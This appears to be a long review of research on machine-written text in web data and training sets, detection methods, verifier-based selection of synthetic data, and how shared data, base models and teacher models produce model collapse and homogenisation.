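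The teams prepared their pages differently, which probably matters more. Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of everything Common Crawl had captured. But even if all of those were human-written, the AI-written share of English pages would still be around 19%. The team also removed menus and other standard page elements, whereas Pew used all the text on the page, which could hide signs of AI writing. Visokay's team also seems to have used a more lenient cut-off, since its detector flagged more of the old pages. Neither team tested how much each difference contributes.

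The corrected figures are less reliable outside English. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, more than the 20.2% of such pages that Visokay's team estimate are written or edited by machine now. For pages with no English, they estimate 17.0%, but the detector caught only 36% of the machine-written text in their non-English test set. It must therefore have flagged only about 6% of these pages, and the correction added the rest. Their narrow 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, assumes that the model behind these corrections is right.

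New language models make detection harder. He and Govindan rely on Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. It sometimes mistakes well-known human text for machine output, which led them to misclassify a site that hosts the Bible. In 2025 their method recognised nearly all the sites they had made with the website builder Wix. After Wix changed its software in September 2026, the method recognised none of 67 new Wix sites. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

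He and Govindan therefore treat their results as lower bounds. Their estimate for newly archived sites fell from 25.0% in early 2025 to 20.9% in early 2026, but the drop may have come from the detector missing more machine-written text rather than from a change in the web. Pangram's commercial detector did recognise the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

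### Whether the web has become less varied or less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the growth in machine-written text has changed the web. For each monthly sample from August 2022 to May 2025, they calculated the share of AI text and compared it with measures of variety, accuracy and tone.

In months with a higher share of AI text, sites were more similar in meaning, as measured by the average embedding similarity between them (a correlation of 0.47, $p = 0.004$). The average similarity was 0.070 among sites with AI text, about a third higher than the 0.053 among the others, but both values are close to zero on a scale where identical texts score 1.

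A correlation over time doesn't show that AI text caused the change, because anything else that grew over the same period would correlate too. The mix of topics is another possible cause. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites, compared with 59.9% of the rest. Businesses selling similar services may well publish similar pages, whether a person or an AI writes them.

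Dolezal's team had a language model extract factual claims from the sites and paid 50 people to check them. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of AI text. The team also found no significant loss of variety in writing style, measured by the overlap in three-character sequences, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed thought individual styles were disappearing. But with fewer than 36 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The clearest change was that the share of cheerful pages rose with the share of AI text.

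These results concern text on the web by mid-2025. They suggest that training a model on recent web pages would expose it to a slightly narrower range of meanings than training it on older pages. They don't show model collapse, because the researchers did not follow models from one generation to the next.

### From web page to training set

Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and developers generally train on filtered versions of it. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the filtering steps for one public version, FineWeb, none of which is aimed at machine-written text. FineWeb's developers extract the text of each page, remove sites on a blocklist and keep pages that a classifier recognises as English. They then discard pages with signs of poor quality, such as heavy repetition, and remove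 near-duplicates.

Removing duplicates does little to filter out machine-written text, because a model can write thousands of different articles on one subject. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its posts to one invented author. FineWeb's developers look for duplicates only within each crawl, as *RedSage* (2026) points out, so a page that stays online for years can enter the data many times. This probably favours older, human-written pages, which Common Crawl has had more chances to capture.

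Quality filters don't stop fluent machine-written text either. Before testing any site, He and Govindan removed pages that failed the quality filter of Dolma, another public training set. Every mostly machine-written site they found therefore had at least 15 pages that passed. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred system, reports a similar problem with advertisements and pages written to rank well in search engines, which got through the developers' first two filters.

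Some filters might even favour machine-written text. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, keep pages that a classifier rates as educational, and they trained the classifier on ratings by a Llama model. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its rating enough for it to pass. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the developers of another training set, DCLM, trained a filter using text generated by a language model as examples of good text. If such filters score the even, explanatory prose that chatbots tend to write higher than other text, filtering could raise the machine-written share.

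The simplest way to keep machine-written text out of a dataset is to use a date cut-off. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) discarded everything written since ChatGPT's release to ensure that its human examples were written by people. A model trained with the same cut-off would have no information about recent events.

Many training sets stop somewhat later. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose web data include FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection built from crawls between 2013 and April 2024. In early 2024, Pew found signs of AI writing on 3.8% of English .com pages, and Visokay's team estimated 7.0% for .com pages in all languages. Most of the crawls in FineWeb-2 predate ChatGPT, so its machine-written share is probably no more than a few per cent, unless the filters favoured such text. A developer who adds crawls from 2025 and 2026 will collect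 far more machine-written text.

Disclosures such as *EngGPT2*'s let outsiders make rough estimates like this one, but they don't give the share of synthetic text. Even when developers say they filter their data, outsiders may not be able to tell what kind of text the filter tends to keep. Meta, for example, has not released the details of how it trained Llama 3's quality classifier.

No published study appears to have measured what share of a real pre-training corpus was written by language models. The closest is *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which looks at tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, which it generates with a simple statistical method rather than a language model. Two web crawls had captured 36 maze pages, and the researchers found one of them when they searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents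 from those crawls. When they rebuilt the filtering process, it let through 3.0% of the maze pages. A filter that lets through some nonsense will presumably let through far more of a chatbot's fluent prose.

### Detecting synthetic text in a corpus

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method that estimates the machine-written share of a corpus from word frequencies, without classifying each document. If a word occurs in 1% of human documents, 5% of machine-written ones and 2% of a mixed collection, then a quarter of the collection is machine-written. The method finds the share that best fits the frequencies of many words. It needs human and machine-written examples of the same kind of text, which are easier to find for scientific papers than for the whole web.

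*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a warning score for whole corpora. The score combines the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each text. The method uses text from before the spread of generative AI as a baseline, and flags a corpus whose values are unusually far from that baseline. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because a simple version raised four times as many false alarms as intended.

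Researchers can also look for traces of synthetic data in a finished model. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 synthetic documents and then tested whether they could identify which documents it was trained on. Their method did somewhat better than four earlier ones. But the model was trained on each document ten times, and the researchers already had the documents to test. An outsider trying to estimate how much unknown synthetic text went into a model would have neither advantage.

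Developers who find synthetic text in their training data may not benefit from removing it. Myakala's team fine-tuned a model on contaminated data and it lost no accuracy, so they could not show that removing the synthetic text would help. They also found that removing more text than is synthetic risks making the model worse.

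## Synthetic data made on purpose, filtered and checked

Developers often deliberately train on synthetic data and get better models. This is compatible with the experiments on collapse, because data made for this purpose usually contain information from outside the model that generated them. A model learns nothing new about the world from random samples of its own output, but it can learn from samples that were based on real documents or selected using known answers.

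### What enters from outside the model

In rephrasing, developers give a model a real document and have it write the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article. The facts come from the document, so rephrasing a page about a rare disease can bring that disease into the new training set even if the model would almost never have mentioned it unprompted. The rewriting may lose or garble some details.

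Text that a model writes from scratch contains much less outside information. The developer supplies a topic and some instructions, and the rest comes from what the model learned in training. Varying the topics makes the text cover more subjects but doesn't correct the model's mistakes about them. Such text can still teach a weaker model a good deal, as in distillation.

Some methods fall between these two. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted mathematical concepts from web pages, recombined them at random and had language models write questions and answers about the combinations. They trained Llama models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 71.3% on a standard mathematics test. They also predict that gains level off near 300 billion tokens, which is more than 60 times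 the largest data set they used. The same fitted curves show the 3-billion-parameter model overtaking the 8-billion one at a trillion tokens, which suggests that the curves are unreliable that far beyond the data.

When answers can be checked, the check adds outside information after the model has written them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 50. A program that recognises the correct solution can turn those 50 attempts into one sound training example. Each yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit of information that the model did not already have. Checking cannot supply a solution that the model never produces.

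### Rewritten web pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rephrased web pages with synthetic text written from scratch. They trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each. Their real data were unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in a clear, Wikipedia-like style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

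The team trained models on each kind alone and on mixtures with real pages, then measured test loss on a wide range of English text. These are the results for models with a billion parameters:

| Synthetic text | Alone | Two-thirds of the mixture | One-third of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages | No better than real pages | Better than real pages | Better, by a similar margin |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than real pages | Worse than real pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

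With large amounts of data, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds real pages reached the same test loss five to ten times faster than models trained on real pages alone. Part of this gain may come from cleaning up the text, because the real pages were unfiltered, and carefully filtered real pages might have narrowed the gap.

The best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as models and data sets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the paper lists no shares between 20% and 50% for this search, while the main experiments used 33%.

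Pages rewritten by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were more useful as training data than those from a 3-billion-parameter model. Pages from the 70-billion-parameter model were no better than those from the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style pages were consistently worse.

Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse only with the textbook data, which led to higher test loss, especially in small training sets. This meets the loosest definition that Schaeffer's team collected, which counts any increase in loss over real data as collapse. But it fits poorly with the theory behind *Strong Model Collapse*, which predicts that a fixed share of flawed data matters more as the training set grows. With one-third textbooks, the disadvantage instead became an advantage as the training set grew. When Kang's team extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, real pages alone had the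 highest remaining loss, higher than any textbook mixture.

The synthetic texts used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages, but the team did not test whether rare facts survived.

The study also covers only one generation. All the synthetic text came from existing models, and none of the newly trained models generated training data for a successor. A mixture that speeds up training once could still reduce variety if repeated over several generations.

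Companies use synthetic data at different stages of training. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft argues in its Phi-4 report that textbook-style data in pre-training particularly helps with reasoning, but acknowledges that it risks weak factual grounding and more invented facts. In its 2025 account of Llama 4, Meta describes using synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pre-training and post-training.

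### Unchecked examples over three rounds

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested unfiltered synthetic examples in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five kinds of task. Synthetic examples made up 0% to 50% of the training data, and some chains ran for three rounds.

After one round, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 24.1% with no synthetic data, 22.8% with 20%, 19.3% with 30% and 14.2% with 50%. Reading comprehension suffered least, probably because the answers were in the passages provided. The researchers conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe and that damage accelerates beyond 30%.

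These thresholds are doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model on the same task with the same 30% share scores 23.8% after one round, barely below the baseline, and 18.9% after three. The formula for a safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, but the figure in the text is 27%. Synthetic examples also seem to have replaced real ones, so having fewer real examples may explain part of the decline. The study supports the claim that unchecked synthetic examples do more harm as their share grows, but it doesn't establish a precise limit.

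### Generate, score, keep, retrain

To select synthetic data, a developer has a model generate many samples, scores each one with a verifier, keeps those that pass and trains the next model on them. Suppose that 70% of 1,000 generated answers are correct, and that the verifier passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones:

| | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 630 |
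| Wrong | 300 | 60 |
| Share correct | 70% | 91% |

The improvement depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 4.5 here. A stricter verifier that passed 9% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones would also leave a set that is 91% correct, but the developer would have to generate ten times as many answers to end up with a set of the same size.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier must be in a simple case. A model learns to sort items into two classes from unlimited synthetic examples, a share $p$ of which have the wrong label. The verifier passes correct labels at a rate $\phi$ and wrong labels at a rate $\psi$. They prove that the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

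$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and gets every item wrong if $p$ is above this limit. The condition is the same as $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that more than half of the kept labels must be correct. With only two classes and unlimited data, the correct majority outweighs the errors.

With the verifier in the example, the limit is 82%, so the generator could be wrong four times out of five. Without a verifier the limit is 50%, so a developer whose generator has an error rate of 30% would not need one in this idealised setting. With finite data, cleaner labels help even when the error rate is below the limit. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that more data can hurt when the verifier is weak. With one such verifier, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than larger sets.

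They then tested selection on a network that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices. After training on 200,000 solved examples, the network was accurate to within 1% for about 20% of new matrices. At least one of its 50 top-ranked predictions was that accurate for 60% of matrices. The top-ranked prediction met that standard for only 19%, so the network often produced a good answer without ranking it first.

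A new network that trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the network that made them. When the verifier kept only accurate predictions, accuracy nearly doubled. The break-even point was a limit of about 0.65 in the formula above, equivalent to keeping all the accurate predictions and about half of the inaccurate ones. Only about a third of the kept predictions would then be accurate, whereas the theory requires a majority. A smaller share is probably enough here because wrong numerical answers differ from one another, whereas in a two-class problem all wrong labels for an example are the same.

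In their other experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a large collection of human-written summaries of news articles, then had it summarise all the articles. One verifier compared each synthetic summary with the human-written one and kept the eighth with the greatest word overlap. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the human summaries. The check relied on a human-written summary of every article, so it brought real data into the process.

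Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was not better at selecting summaries for training. When Feng and colleagues kept the ones that Llama 3 scored as most predictable, the result was about as good as choosing at random. When they used Llama 2's own predictions instead, the new model improved on the original. They suggest that Llama 2's selection favoured examples that were easy to learn. They recommend estimating the verifier's pass rates on the generator's actual output before training, because the limit calculated from these rates closely tracked the final results.

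### Where repeated selection leads

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repeating this kind of selection in linear regression. In their theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the rule to be learned and accepts data points close enough to that estimate.

Repeated selection provably draws the model towards the verifier's estimate if the number of kept samples grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change the end result. Any improvement therefore lasts only if the verifier's estimate is closer to the truth than the first model was.

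For example, suppose that the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 8.8 and the verifier's estimate is 10.4. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the results are:

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Long run | 10.4 | 0.4 |

The model is exactly right after two rounds. Further selection makes it worse, but it still ends up closer to the truth than it began.

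Yi and colleagues also tested selection on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures, and a second network, the verifier, to tell real pictures from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated pictures that the verifier rated most realistic for each digit. The best generator reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.2 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without selection, the pictures deteriorated badly.

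The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real pictures, so the generator indirectly benefited from far more than 500. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures improved the generator less, and with some of them the generator got worse.

In a news-summary test with a small language model, selecting synthetic summaries by comparing them with human-written ones improved the results for several rounds before they levelled off. Without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting value for all 15 rounds, with no clear decline.

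The number of samples in each round may also matter. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used an answer-scoring model to select synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. When every round used the same number of samples, performance improved and then declined. Increasing the number each round usually led to steadier gains, although some of those runs also declined eventually. The theory of Yi and colleagues suggests two possible causes of the decline, sampling noise and the verifier's bias, and larger samples reduce only the noise.

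### How selection removes variety

A verifier can make data more accurate but less varied. Suppose every answer is correct and 5% are unusual. If the verifier passes 90% of ordinary answers but only 60% of unusual ones, the unusual share falls to 3.4% after one round. Even if each new model reproduces the kept data perfectly, the share falls below 0.7% after five rounds. Generating more samples does not prevent this loss, just as it does not prevent the loss caused by decoding rules that favour likely words.

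Yi and colleagues saw this tendency in their digit experiment, where the verifier was more likely to reject kinds of picture that were hard to generate. They selected pictures separately for each digit because the easy digits would otherwise have dominated the training set. This kept the ten digits balanced but did not protect unusual ways of writing each one.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* shows that keeping all earlier data does not prevent this loss. It analyses a bell curve refitted in each round to all the data collected so far. Without selection, the curve keeps nearly all its variance in the long run, about 98% with 100 items per round. If the developer adds only the samples closest to a preferred target, the paper proves that the variance shrinks to zero at least as fast as a power of the number of rounds.

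The simplest case, with large samples and a target at the centre of the curve, shows where the power law comes from. Let $k$ be the variance of the kept samples as a fraction of the variance of all the samples generated in that round. After round $t$, the collection consists of $t$ older batches and one new one, so its variance is

$$V_t = \frac{t+k}{t+1}\,V_{t-1} = \left(1-\frac{1-k}{t+1}\right)V_{t-1}$$

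Over many rounds, this makes the variance shrink roughly as $t^{-(1-k)}$:

| Samples kept in each round | $k$ | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Central 90% | 0.62 | 45% | 20% |
| Central 50% | 0.14 | 14% | 2% |
| Central 25% | 0.03 | 10% | 1% |

When each new batch is added to the earlier data, a filter that rejects only the most unusual tenth of the samples removes more than half of the variance within ten rounds. If each batch replaced the earlier data instead, less than 1% of the variance would remain after ten rounds. Accumulation slows the loss but does not stop it.

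The paper's experiments with image generators gave mixed results. The researchers imagined ten institutions, such as hospitals, that could not share their data, so each had only a narrow set of real pictures to check against. On CIFAR-10, three existing selection methods gave a recall (a measure of variety) of 0.35 to 0.47 after ten rounds, against 0.48 for random choice. On photographs of celebrities, the same methods reached 0.46 to 0.51, against 0.28 for random choice. So biased selection can preserve more variety than random choice, perhaps because random choice also lets in badly distorted pictures.

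The researchers then built shared references from all ten institutions' data without exchanging the pictures themselves. On each of the three image collections they tested, selection against these references raised recall to between 0.57 and 0.71, higher than with random choice or the existing methods.

### Easy examples, hard examples and reduced weights

Selection can favour atypical samples. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses which examples to keep when training a linear classifier. If the labels are correct and data are plentiful, it is best to keep only the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the classes. For a classifier with 40 input features, the best training set contains just 80 of these examples.

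Dohmatob finds that when synthetic labels may be wrong, keeping easy examples can limit collapse, because these examples agree most strongly with a good selection rule. If data are scarce and the rule matches the labels poorly, keeping everything can be best. Developers who don't trust their synthetic data therefore have a reason to prefer easy examples, though this may reduce variety.

Developers can also keep all the data and reduce the influence of some of it during training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues do this without identifying the synthetic texts, by using a truncated loss that ignores words the model already predicts with confidence. Llama 2's selection of its own summaries did the opposite and kept the most predictable texts.

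Both approaches brought gains, but on different measures. Feng's team improved the quality of summaries after one round, while the truncated loss mainly slowed the forgetting of old texts over several rounds. It also kept the word frequencies in generated text closer to those in the original Wikipedia articles. This suggests that it preserves some variety, though overall word frequencies are weak evidence about rare facts.

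### Why correctness is easier to check than variety

People can often check an answer that they could not find themselves. Anyone who can multiply can check a proposed factorisation of a large number, and a programmer can run generated code against tests. Each check covers one sample, so a developer can repeat it for millions of samples and discard the failures.

Checking synthetic records one by one does not show whether the whole collection is varied enough. Every record in a synthetic archive of patients could be medically sound while hundreds of rare diseases were missing. To find the gap, the developer would need to know which diseases should appear and how often.

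Even with such a list, the check takes far more data. If a model correctly includes a disease in one of every 20,000 records, a developer has to generate about 60,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to estimate its frequency. The expected frequency has to come from real records, which are scarcest for the rarest diseases. Quotas like the one Yi and colleagues used for each digit can protect a rare group, but only if somebody has listed it.

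## How shared data, base models and teachers make models alike

A developer who selects synthetic data carefully can keep a model accurate and reasonably varied, but the model may still resemble those of other developers. This happens when developers train on the same data, start from the same base model or use each other's models as teachers. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 combine several of these causes, because they all learned from R1 and started from either Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models.

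### Training on the same web pages

In the disclosures that Vu and colleagues reviewed, most of them from before 2024, Common Crawl is not the only source that models from different companies share:

| Model | Developer | Disclosed sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Common Crawl, WebText2, two collections of books, Wikipedia |
| Llama 1 | Meta | Common Crawl, C4, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Stack Exchange |
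| Phi-2 | Microsoft | Filtered Common Crawl, The Stack, Stack Overflow, synthetic textbooks |

The datasets overlap more than their names suggest. C4 is a filtered copy of part of Common Crawl, and Stack Overflow is a Stack Exchange site. Newer public datasets such as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma also come wholly or largely from Common Crawl. Pages that Common Crawl missed are therefore absent from all of these datasets unless another source supplied them.

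Some developers also have data that their competitors lack. Meta says it trained Llama 4 partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Such data can make a model more distinctive, although the conversations presumably include replies written by Meta's earlier models.

Two developers who list Common Crawl as a source may train on few of the same pages. Suppose an archive holds 100 billion pages and each developer picks 10 billion at random. About 10% of each developer's pages will also be in the other's set. If both first apply the same quality filter, which keeps 20 billion pages, and then each pick 10 billion from those, the overlap rises to about 50%. If both download the same finished dataset, it is 100%. Popular filters and ready-made datasets can therefore make training sets much more alike than a shared archive alone does.

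The effect of shared data is easiest to calculate when two models each estimate a single average from training sets of the same size. Shared items push both estimates off in the same direction, while the other items affect each estimate independently. The correlation between the two models' errors then equals the fraction of items they have in common, so it is 0.5 when half the items overlap. If both developers collect ten times as much data with the same overlap, both errors shrink but the correlation stays at 0.5.

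### Building on the same base model

Developers who adapt someone else's base model often publish the result on Hugging Face, a public repository where a model's page can list the model it was adapted from. Researchers can use these links to draw a family tree that starts with a base model and branches into its adaptations, then adaptations of those.

A long list of models may therefore come from just a few independent pre-training runs. If half the models in a collection descend from one base, 30% from another and 20% from a third, the chance that two models picked at random share a base is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$, or 38%, however many thousands of models the collection contains.

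One common way of adapting a model shows why descendants keep so much of their base. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model's weights (its adjustable numbers) unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For one table of weights $W_0$, the adapted version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables of new numbers, $r$ is their width, called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8 the developer trains only 65,536 new ones, or 0.4% as many. Two companies that adapt the same base in this way have models with identical copies of $W_0$ inside them.

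Suppose a base model gives the wrong dose for a rarely used drug, and 50 companies adapt it for customer service, programming or legal work. Their training examples never mention the drug, so most of the 50 models will probably repeat the mistake. Even full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, corrects only mistakes that its examples cover. If the developer later fixes the base model, the 50 adapted models stay unchanged until each company rebuilds its own.

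Fifty separately pre-trained models could also share the mistake if they all learned from the same faulty web page. But they would differ in how much that page influenced them and in what else they had learned about the drug, so some might get the dose right.

A base model can also affect the opinions expressed by models built on it. In experiments by Kovač's team, chains trained on politically different tweets drifted towards a similar position, possibly because of the base model's own leanings.

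### Learning from each other's output

A teacher passes its own errors to all its students. In the earlier example of a model that estimates one average, if a teacher learns from $T$ real items and two students each learn from $M$ items that it generated, the correlation between the students' errors is $M/(M+T)$. This is 0.5 when $M$ equals $T$, and 0.9 when $M$ is nine times $T$. Students that train on more of the teacher's output copy its estimate more closely, so they become more alike.

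On the web, models can be both teachers and students. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested this in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics problems. Both copies also trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books. In each of 15 subsequent update rounds, each model responded to prompts from its own subject, and both could then train on the pooled responses. Neither model trained directly on the other's real dataset.

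The researchers compared training sets with no synthetic data, half synthetic data and only synthetic data. In the half-synthetic sets, the rest consisted of equal parts of the model's own subject data and BookCorpus. These are the test losses for the version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters:

| | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
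| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the data was synthetic, each model improved a good deal on the other's subject and got barely any worse on its own. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, or from about 7 to 4 in perplexity. When all the data was synthetic, the models still learned from each other, but the mathematics model's perplexity on its own subject doubled.

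Exchanging data also removed most of the models' specialisation. At the start, their losses differed by 0.8 on mathematics and 0.9 on science. Both gaps shrank to 0.1 when half the data was synthetic, but widened to 1.3 without any exchange. With the exchange, a user of both models would have gained a second competent model in each subject but lost much of the difference between the two.

Vu and colleagues found the same pattern with OPT-350m and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried groups of three, adding a model trained on reasoning questions. In the Llama group with half synthetic data, this model's loss on its own questions rose from 2.3 to 2.6. The exchange probably didn't cause this rise, because the loss rose more, to 2.8, with no synthetic data.

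To measure how alike the two smaller Llama models' outputs were, the researchers calculated the embedding similarity of their responses to the same prompts:

| Prompts from | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BookCorpus | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

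The results without synthetic data show the effect of a shared dataset alone. Similarity rose on BookCorpus, which both models trained on, and fell on the two subjects they trained on separately. Once the models trained on each other's output, similarity rose on all three kinds of prompt.

It is harder to say how much valuable variety the pair lost. Two models that have both learned to solve a mathematics problem should give similar answers, so some of the rise in similarity reflects better answers. The researchers did not measure the similarity between two models trained on the real data from both subjects, which would have been a useful baseline. They also did not count how many different answers each model could give, so the similarity scores don't show that either model's range became narrower.

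The set-up may also have made it easier for the models to learn from each other than it would be on the web. The prompts were real questions from the subject datasets, so every round drew on real data. The updates were small, with each model in the 15-round experiments training on about 400 short passages per round, according to the published settings. Both models started from the same base, so the experiment doesn't show how well knowledge passes between unrelated models.

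### Why exchange can spread knowledge or dilute it

The mathematical part of the study uses linear regression to explain how a model can learn something that its own data don't contain. In a simplified case without noise, the correct value of some quantity is 8. Model B has real data on the quantity and starts at 8, while model A has none and starts at 0. In each round, both models generate equal amounts of data about it, which are pooled. A learns only from the pool, while B gives equal weight to the pool and its own real data.

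After one round, A moves to 4, the average of the two. B falls to 6, because half its training data now suggest 4. From then on both improve:

| Round | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 6.9 |
| Long run | 8 | 8 |

B's real data keep moving the pool towards the truth, so A eventually reaches a value that its own data never supported. B becomes temporarily less accurate as a result. If B stopped using its real data after the start, both models would move to 4 in the first round and stay there, in perfect agreement but wrong.

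### Who trains on whom

In Vu's experiments every model learns from the whole group, but real developers choose their sources. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these choices as a network. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Each source of real data is also a point, with arrows leading only out of it.

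They compare each model's error after $t$ rounds, $r_t$, with the error $r_t^*$ it would have if it had trained on the same amount of real data. A model collapses, by their definition, if the ratio has no upper limit:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{r_t}{r_t^*} = \infty$$

Whether models collapse depends on which of them have access to a stable source, meaning one that never retrains. This can be a supply of real data or a model that its developer has stopped updating. A model that retrains without learning from a stable source, even indirectly, will collapse. So will every model that learns from it, directly or through others. All other models avoid collapse.

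Three models, A, B and C, are enough to see how this works. Let each estimate one average, starting from equally large sets of real data and retraining every round on a new set of the same size. The errors below are the expected squared errors as multiples of $r_t^*$:

| Training data after the start | A, B, C after 10 rounds | A, B, C after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A learns from C, B from A, C from B | 11, 11, 11 | 51, 51, 51 |
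| The same, but half of A's data are new real data | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| The same as the first row, but A never retrains | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A and B learn from each other; C learns half from B, half from new real data | 11, 11, 3.5 | 51, 51, 13.5 |
| Each learns equally from all three | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 17.7, 17.7, 17.7 |

In the closed ring, every round adds one more unit of sampling error and nothing removes any. When half of A's data are real, only half of C's mistake reaches A, or a quarter after squaring. The long-run errors then satisfy

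$$V_A = \tfrac{1}{4}V_C + 1, \qquad V_B = V_A + 1, \qquad V_C = V_B + 1$$

which gives 2, 3 and 4. Real data for a single model are enough to stabilise the whole ring, because B and C receive their effect second-hand.

Freezing A has a similar effect without any new real data. A's small initial error stays the same, and the other two stay close to A. In this theory, a frozen model is therefore a stable source, although it would contain no information about later events and its original mistakes would be permanent.

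In the fourth arrangement, model C's error keeps growing even though half its data are new and real in every round. The other half comes from B, whose error also keeps growing, and C's error grows at a quarter of B's rate. If that half came from C's own output instead, C's error would stay within a fixed limit. A developer can therefore add plenty of real data and still see a model's error grow if the model also learns from a source that is cut off from real data.

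The last arrangement, in which all three models' output is pooled, connects collapse with homogenisation. Pooling cancels some of the models' separate mistakes, so errors grow a third as fast as in the closed ring, but the models drift in the same direction. After 50 rounds, the expected squared difference between any two of them is 2 units, compared with 102 in the ring, where the three estimates drift independently. You couldn't tell from the pooled models' close agreement how far they had moved from the truth.

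Wu and colleagues show how much a single link between models can change the result. One of their networks has five models. The first never retrains, and only the third receives real data directly. In simulations, none of the models' errors exceeded five times the benchmark. They then let the first model train on the second's output. Those two now formed a closed loop that supplied all the others, and within 50 rounds the largest error was more than 80 times the benchmark. They repeated the comparison with image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The distance between generated and real images levelled off in the original network and rose in the altered one.

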